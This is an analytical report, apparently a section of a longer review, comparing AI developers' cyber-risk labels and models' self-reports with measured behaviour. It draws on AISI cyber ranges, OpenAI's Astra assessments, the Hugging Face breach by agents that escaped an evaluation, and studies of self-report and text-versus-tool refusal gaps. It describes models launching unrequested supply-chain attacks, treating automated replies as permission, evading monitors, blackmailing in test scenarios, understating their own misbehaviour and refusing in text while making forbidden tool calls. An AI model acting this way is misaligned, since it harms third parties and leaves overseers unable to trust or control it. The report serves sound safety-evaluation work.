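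Anthropic relies heavily on experts to make this judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out this reliance and noted that the newest automated test it knew of appeared in May 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. A randomised trial with experts would be stronger evidence, but harder to run. The essay for METR lists the main difficulties: experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the goal is something new, and research with possible military uses needs closer supervision.

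Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that the essay gives for LAB-Bench, a written test of laboratory knowledge, but four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The essay proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. That would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot take back the copies.

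## Cyber risk levels against simulated attacks and real incidents

Cyber risk labels are quicker to check than biological ones because evaluators can have a model attack a simulated company network as often as they like. On the hardest network AISI has built, the newest model's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AI models have also broken into real organisations, so researchers can compare the labels with those incidents.

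### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, sets two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model can reach each threshold in either of two ways. The table paraphrases the conditions for High from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* and those for Critical from the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

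| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting unknown flaws | Can build working remote exploits against well-defended systems | Can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help |
| Running an attack | Can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | Can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal |

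A model can count as High because it helps human attackers, but to count as Critical it has to manage without them.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

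### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. OpenAI had already said that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. It assessed the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It cited internal tests and expert assessments from the previous few days, but gave no scores. It still acted immediately, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extending its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

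By 1 September OpenAI had dropped the phrase "cannot rule out". In *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and published some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and in the process it found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system from flaws it had discovered.

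This is better evidence than OpenAI gave in August, but it doesn't quite match the definition. The first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did substantially better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier. The definition doesn't require success against the hardest targets, so this result is compatible with the Critical label, but it shows that a model with that label can still fail against some targets.

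A change of definition is unlikely to explain the rise from High to Critical, because the definitions seem to have stayed the same throughout this period. OpenAI published the current version of the framework in April 2025, and its August and September statements about Astra give the same two conditions for Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. By November the main changes were to procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI was still using High and Critical that month, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

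### Two simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network. AISI counts a run as a success only if the model completes the whole attack, and reads the transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate its published results. Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer version finished 6 of 10 in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10.

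The range has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alerts. According to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI concluded in the spring that undefended ranges would soon fail to tell the best models apart. It then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. A security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Nobody deliberately built in a way to break into the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

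On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) showed that this prediction was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed (an infrastructure fault cut one more short), and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12.

| Model | Developer's cyber label | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | None on OpenAI's scale | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 |
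| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | None on OpenAI's scale | The Last Ones: 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Zero Energy: none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 |

### Where the labels follow the results

The Zero Energy results fit OpenAI's labels well. The Critical model succeeded in all 11 attempts, and the High model never did. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network but not how to do it. This is close to the second condition for Critical, which requires a model to carry out an attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. AISI published these results three months after OpenAI assigned the label, so they are a useful check on it. Two models would fall in the expected order half of the time by chance, but a gap this large is much harder to explain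 by chance.

How far the network counts as "hardened" is debatable. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI also had to turn off some of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, also reports that a set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, though he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger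 budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

OpenAI's own scores show a similar pattern for its specialised models. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and kept its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, at High. Both Critical models scored above the High one on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. This is weaker support than AISI's result, because OpenAI both ran the tests and assigned the labels.

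The labels have only two levels, so they show little about differences between models at the same level. High covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3-Codex in February to GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, while results on AISI's tests improved quickly. Success rates can be just as uninformative when models score near the top of a test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, more than two and a half times as much as its successor's.

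### Why two developers' labels don't compare

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview were about equally good at cyberattacks. Each finished 3 of 10 runs of The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of a separate set of expert-level tasks, while Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The companies' labels don't reflect this similarity because they cover different things. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability, while Anthropic's best-known risk rating for Mythos Preview, "very low", was for alignment risk. Neither label can be converted into the other.

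Ten runs are also too few to rank models this close together. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May could easily be chance (P = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). A common scale for the two companies would need a shared definition of the label, and either many more runs or a measure that gives credit for each step.

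### Attacks that nobody asked for

The comparisons so far concern capability, but in September AISI measured something closer to propensity by recording whether models attacked targets outside the scope of a security test. It tested Astra before public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems rely on), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

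If AISI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with Astra completing 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol completing 3. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (P ≈ 0.006).

The rate also partly reflects capability, because a model has to be able to finish an attack for AISI to count it:

rate of completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

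Suppose both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%, they would have completed attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, despite being equally inclined to attack. AISI's other observations suggest that success rate is not the only difference, since Astra also engaged in various other unsanctioned activities more often than the earlier models.

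Confusion about permission may have caused some of Astra's attacks. It often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Ambiguous instructions cannot explain every case, however, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

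OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion four weeks earlier, calling Astra its "most aligned model to date". It had built honeypots (tempting but forbidden targets) to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. It also replayed many of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation and counted serious signs of misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts.

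| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed, unrequested attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: tests with an attempt on a honeypot | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Ranking the models by cyber label gives the same order as AISI's test but the reverse order in both of OpenAI's tests. The specialised models' results also contradict the label. In a honeypot test, GPT-6 Cyber overstepped in less than 1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Cyber in about 5%, according to The Insider. If this was the same test that OpenAI gave to GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of about 5% and 56%, although both are labelled High.

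The results probably conflict in part because OpenAI had trained Astra to respect explicit safety restrictions, and its honeypots tested a similar situation. The honeypots came from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident in July. A model can learn to avoid the mistake that caused one incident and still make a different mistake in an unfamiliar setting, such as AISI's. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Even in the simulated coding tasks, where Astra had fewer serious flags overall, it was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for login credentials, according to Socket.

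Evaluation awareness makes all of these rates uncertain. AISI considers it the main limitation of its study, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was simulated. A model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or hold back if it suspects a safety test, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 29.2%.

### Whether the label was meant to predict this

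OpenAI defines High and Critical cyber risk by what a model can do, not by how often it attacks without being asked. The Critical label predicts this propensity poorly, but OpenAI never defined it as a prediction of propensity.

The label is also relevant to unrequested attacks, because a model's capability affects how far it gets and how much damage it causes if it oversteps. OpenAI therefore says that its safeguards for a Critical model must cover both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. To estimate the risk from unauthorised actions, a regulator would need both the capability label and a separate measurement of the model's propensity to take them, since a high value for one does not imply a high value for the other.

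### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026 that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cyber evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the attack to one of OpenAI's unreleased models. That model had at most a High label at the time, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, and OpenAI has said twice that Astra was not involved.

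The break-in does not prove that the model deserved a Critical label, because a single case doesn't show that it could exploit "many" hardened systems, or that Hugging Face's systems were hardened in the framework's sense. But there is evidence that OpenAI's assessment of the model's capability was too low. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

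The incident also showed a gap in what the labels require. The framework requires safeguards before release at the High level, but requires them during development only at the Critical level. The agents broke out during development, so a correct High label would not by itself have required the company to contain them. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so some protection during development now applies below the Critical level. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

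Comparing incident counts across labels would be misleading, because a stricter label brings more monitoring and isolation, which should prevent some incidents. If Critical models cause fewer incidents than High ones, the label would look like a poor predictor of danger even though it may be working well. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when doctors give the best treatment to the sickest patients. A fair comparison would test models with different labels under the same safeguards, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than in the real world.

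The July incident at AISI involved models from two developers, but it is hardly a better test. Mythos 5 took all but two of the unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took those two. The actions were not independent, so the models cannot be ranked by how many each took.

### Results with the safeguards off

Developers can reply that these tests do not represent the products people use. AISI ran both Zero Energy and the September study without the usual cyber safeguards, and it notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it saw in September. OpenAI also restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring can stop a task if it detects unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the production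 safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

The lack of safeguards is a good reason not to treat 29.2% as the rate at which Astra attacks strangers' software in ordinary use. It does not explain why Astra's rate was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because AISI tested both without safeguards. It also does not explain the conflict with OpenAI's honeypots, since OpenAI ran those tests without active cyber safeguards too. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for a capability label, because the label is supposed to determine which safeguards the model needs.

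The reply is also weaker for models under development. In the Hugging Face attack, the safeguards that OpenAI says could have stopped it did not cover the evaluation. OpenAI bases that claim on its own tests, which it ran when it already knew what the attack looked like, and a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

Safeguards that rely on reading a model's reasoning may become less effective as models improve. The OpenAI card reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors during sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to. These results make it harder to assume that monitoring would catch the attacks AISI recorded, though they don't show that Astra hides misbehaviour without being told to.

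OpenAI's release decisions depend on more than the cyber label. It released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September, with limits on access, but then held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says that model needed more time to meet its safety standards, which now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

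## What models say about themselves against what they do

AISI had to build a simulation and run Astra in it many times to find out how often the model attacked targets outside its task. Asking a model how it would behave takes seconds, so many researchers use its answers as a proxy score for propensity. Some give models personality questionnaires, while others describe a hypothetical situation and ask what the model would do.

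### From an answer to an action

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and score the model's reply. In TrustLLM, a widely cited example, a prompt casts the model as a babysitter and presents the options of exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe as the parents asked.

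Judging a system's safety in practice from such replies requires two inferences. The first, *scaffold-generalization*, is from a model's answer about a situation to how an agent built on that model would behave in it. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a stream of information. The second, *situation-generalization*, is from the situations a test covers to all the others the system will meet.

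Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the first inference with an invented question. The model reads that it works inside an AI company, that an email says a new version will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it would. A real agent in that position would receive a cheerful email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. It would have to notice that the email concerned it, think of copying itself, and do so in many small steps, adjusting to the results as it went. The scaffold would also prompt it to plan and let it store notes. The question omits all of this and suggests the copying to the model directly.

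The evidence that these differences matter is uneven. Models often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and if two answers about the same situation conflict, at least one is a false prediction. In one study, a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, against 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that tools affect a system's capability, but it doesn't establish that they affect how the system tends to behave. Agents also carry out some harmful requests that the same models refuse in conversation, which the next section covers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and leave it to experiments to determine whether models' answers match their actions.

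### Borrowed human questionnaires

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave human personality questionnaires to several older open-weight models. They compared the scores with the models' choices in written scenarios about 20 traits, such as organisation and financial risk-taking. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two differed by 22.7 points on average, and by at least 40 points for a fifth of the model-trait pairs. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models often scored as more impulsive on the questionnaires than their choices suggested.

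The scenario choices were also only text, and they depended on the model's role. A model's profile when it chose for itself correlated at only 0.63, on average, with its profile when it worked on a task. So even without tools, a model's statement of what it would do is an imperfect guide to how it behaves on a task.

Questionnaires designed for humans may cover tendencies that have no counterpart in a language model, such as acting rashly when upset. The model's answers about those tendencies would be uninformative even if it could describe itself perfectly.

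### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this objection by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. One item reads: "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Of the items, 240 were statements for the model to rate on a five-point scale, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Contreras put each item to 25 models from 17 developers 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, to select 100 of the rated statements and sort them into five traits.

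To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each trait, and collected five replies to each request from every model, 2,500 in all. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the five traits, and three language models acting as graders rated all 2,500. The table shows how the models' scores correlated.

| Trait (high score) | Self-report and people | Self-report and model graders | People and model graders |
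|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

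Verbosity may be a partial exception, but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). With only 25 models, the results for single traits are all imprecise. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of the gap between those ratings and the models' self-reports. Even with that noise, a perfect self-report would have correlated with the ratings at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. After correcting for noise, the correlations for every trait except verbosity were between −0.18 and 0.26. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five traits and agreed best with the model graders' ratings, yet did not correlate positively with self-reports.

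Self-reported guardedness did correlate with one measure of behaviour, the number of refusal phrases in a model's replies, at 0.39, although the interval just included zero. Contreras set this count aside because it correlated at −0.42 with the human ratings of guardedness. Using those ratings to discard the one measure that supported self-report is somewhat circular. But the count was also almost unrelated to the model graders' ratings, which suggests that it was a poor measure of caution. A more serious limitation is that 20 everyday requests may give a model few occasions to show caution.

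### Why high reliability did not bring validity

The questionnaire was highly consistent by the usual internal checks. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15. Cronbach's α, which measures how closely the items for one trait correlate, was at least 0.93 for every trait.

The first figure shows that a model gives the same answers when asked again, and α shows that models which agree with one item about caution tend to agree with the others. Neither measures behaviour, so a model that had learned a fixed description of itself during training would do well on both, whether or not the description was true. Contreras suggests that training does shape how models talk about themselves without making the description match what they do.

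The reliability also did not extend across formats. Contreras's ranking of the models by their answers to the scenario items was unrelated to the ranking by rated statements about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two methods lack convergent validity. At least one kind of item must therefore be a poor measure of the tendencies, and we can tell this without observing how the models reply to users.

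### Model graders that agree with self-report

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model graders' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. If Contreras had used only model graders, self-report would have seemed to be a good measure of responsiveness. The difference between the correlations is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

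Part of the difference could be noise, because people rated far fewer replies than the model graders did. To check whether noise is enough to explain it, suppose that all three scores reflect one real quality and are otherwise unrelated, and that self-report, the model graders and people correlate with this quality at a, b and c. Then self-report should correlate with the graders at ab, the graders with people at bc, and self-report with people at ac. Multiplying the first two gives ab²c, which cannot exceed ac when all three are positive. So self-report should correlate with people's ratings at no less than 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31.

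The observed 0.18 is lower, which suggests that self-report and the graders share something that people's ratings lack. However, the uncertainty is too large to rule out that all three are noisy measures of a single quality, and Contreras calls the result suggestive. The correlation between self-report and the graders remained strong after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. One possible explanation is that the graders and the models under test learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

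Several graders would not expose a bias they all share, so researchers should also have people rate a sample of the same replies. The other four traits show no such pattern, so the problem may be limited to broad, flattering qualities such as helpfulness. A shared bias also cannot explain why self-report usually fails, because it would raise agreement between self-report and the graders.

### Asking agents about their habits

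Contreras studied replies in conversation. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions while working on 86 everyday tasks. A model grader classified each run on 23 habits, such as whether the agent asks questions before answering and what it does when the user's requirements conflict. Song and colleagues then asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about how they typically behave.

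A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 did little better than chance (34.8%), and GPT-5.6 Terra did best (69.6%). Few of these habits are embarrassing, so the models had little incentive to hide them. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because anyone who knows how AI assistants usually behave could do better without knowing anything about the particular model.

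### Knowledge of oneself or of AI assistants

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) added the missing comparison between what models say they will do and what they do. They used nine tests of behaviour, including reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking policy. Each test has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model drops a correct answer after the user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

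Contreras asked whether self-report shows which models are more cautious or verbose, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked whether it shows where a given model is most likely to misbehave. They tested six small and medium-sized models, as well as three frontier models with and without extra reasoning. They fixed their methods and main claims in advance and scored the final data once.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
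|---|---|
| Direct question: how often would you do this? | 0.04 |
| Question about which of the model's values would win | 0.09 |
| Direct question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Paired comparison: which of two situations makes it likelier? | 0.22 |
| The model sees its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model sees the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
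| New measurement of the model in generated scenarios | 0.14 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models predicted their behaviour better when given more information, but even when they saw the exact test items, asking them about themselves worked no better than asking about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and present it as a description of themselves.

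The best predictor scored 0.53 without consulting the model. It works well when models resemble one another, as they do in which subjects they score poorly on, but it failed (−0.09) on the airline policy test, where they differ most. Accurate self-knowledge would be most useful there, but asking the model directly scored only 0.01. Both figures are rough because each model had only seven conditions on that test.

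Blandfort and Pawar found that direct self-report added nothing detectable once they controlled for the behaviour of other models. Predictions from the exact test items added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20).

More capable models may not give accurate self-reports soon. Frontier models' direct self-reports were no more accurate than smaller models' on the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the interval includes a modest improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict the behaviour in those records, but it also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions were partly out of date. The gains did not carry over broadly to other tests.

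### Understating harm

Self-reports were also too favourable. On average, models predicted rates 19 percentage points below the measured ones. The gap reached 42 points on PropensityBench, which records whether an agent under pressure uses a tool it has been told to avoid. Every model predicted a rate of zero in every PropensityBench condition.

Part of this error comes from asking models about themselves. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave estimates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the final results, so it is less reliable than the ones they planned. Some self-reports are also unflattering. In Liu and colleagues' study, models claimed to be more impulsive than their behaviour showed.

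One explanation is the wording of the question. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a typical agent. Models tend to answer "Would you do this?" with a policy ("I would not"), and a question about agents in general with an estimate of how often it happens. A developer who assigns a low-risk label because a model denies that it would misbehave is relying on the kind of answer most likely to be too low.

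### Changing the format

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know more about themselves than their answers to direct questions show. They used a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which the model reads a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in. Comparing counts from lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate without requiring the model to admit to it. In early trials, these estimates had no correlation with behaviour (0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10). Using slang and a reassurance that "models do this all the time" produced useful answers from one model on one test, but not from the others. The results suggest that models don't know how they would behave, rather than that they are hiding it, though Blandfort and Pawar say they cannot fully separate the two explanations.

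Paired comparison worked better, perhaps because it lets a model rank two situations without stating how often it misbehaves in either. Its correlation with measured behaviour was still weak, at 0.22.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap*, a study of 24 models, that format can have a much larger effect on measured agreement. To measure each model's *stated* preferences, they asked it to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and ranked the values by how often each won. They derived its *revealed* preferences from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas where the values conflict.

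When models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" in the abstract comparisons. But when models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

The explanation is that Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract comparisons, this removed weak preferences that a forced choice would have turned into arbitrary wins. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral almost every time, so the few remaining choices produced a poor ranking. The size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore depends heavily on which answers researchers allow.

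The "revealed" preferences are choices between written options, so even the highest correlation, 0.7, shows only that two kinds of answer agree. Whether either kind predicts what an agent does with tools is still unknown. Adding a model's stated ranking to its instructions did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it.

### When asking beat a behavioural test

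Blandfort and Pawar also tried measuring behaviour again instead of asking about it. They had one model write new scenarios from the short descriptions used in the direct questions, then ran each model under test through them. This was the most expensive method in the study, but its results correlated at only 0.14 with those of the original tests. Paired comparison (0.22) and the question about AI agents in general (0.16) did slightly better at almost no cost, while the direct question about the model itself did worse (0.04).

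They also made this comparison because a model reading a vague description might imagine different situations from those in the test, and so correctly answer a different question. If so, its answers should match its behaviour in the generated scenarios better than in the original test. Mostly, they did not. In an analysis of reward hacking, the answers correlated at 0.18 with behaviour in the original test and at −0.02 with behaviour in the generated scenarios. The generated scenarios matched the answers better only in the test of demographic bias.

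"Better" here means closer to the original tests. Blandfort and Pawar had no outside measure of whether those tests or the generated scenarios were closer to real use. But the result shows that a behavioural test has no automatic advantage over asking a model about itself, because the test can record real behaviour in the wrong situations.

The order reversed on a test in which an agent can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die to protect its goals. The generated scenarios were the best predictor on this test, with a correlation of 0.56, against 0.19 for the direct question. Giving the scenario writer the exact test material lowered the correlation to 0.27. The new scenarios then copied the original's email inbox format but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly every copy of the lethal scenario, although some had misbehaved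 in up to 85% of runs of the original. Testers who generate their own scenarios can guard against this by first checking that the scenarios reproduce misbehaviour they have already observed.

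## Refusals in text against actions through tools

A refusal is also a kind of self-report, in which the model writes that it will not do what it was asked. For a chatbot this is usually true, because it can only produce text, and a reply that stops after "I can't help with that" has withheld the harmful answer. A model with tools can write the same sentence and still carry out the request through its tools.

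The *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, became a common safety score while most models were chatbots. Safety training rewarded refusals in written replies, and benchmarks then counted them, which required only a list of harmful requests and a rule for recognising a refusal. Researchers still use the score for agents. For example, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) treats a higher refusal rate on harmful tasks as better and reports it alongside the harm that agents did. It also reports harm among only the runs without a refusal, which excludes any run in which an agent refused but acted anyway.

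### The GAP benchmark

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) counted those runs. (Despite its title, the paper is unrelated to the study of stated preferences by Mahajan and colleagues.) It tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. The models worked as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. In each field they had four or five simulated tools and access to invented personal data.

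In each field, seven scenarios involved requests for restricted data, most of them using a trick such as a false claim of authority, and two involved requests for permitted data. Cartagena and Teixeira varied the wording, the monitoring and the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), and ran every combination three times. This produced 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 involved restricted data.

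Each run received separate verdicts for its text and its tool calls. The text was safe if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the planted personal data. The tool calls were safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. "GAP" means safe text with a forbidden call. The table shows GPT-5.2's results when the system prompt encouraged it to use tools, with approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

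| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text (refusal, no personal data) | 55 | 211 | 266 |
| Unsafe text | about 66 | about 424 | about 490 |
| Total | about 121 | about 635 | about 756 |

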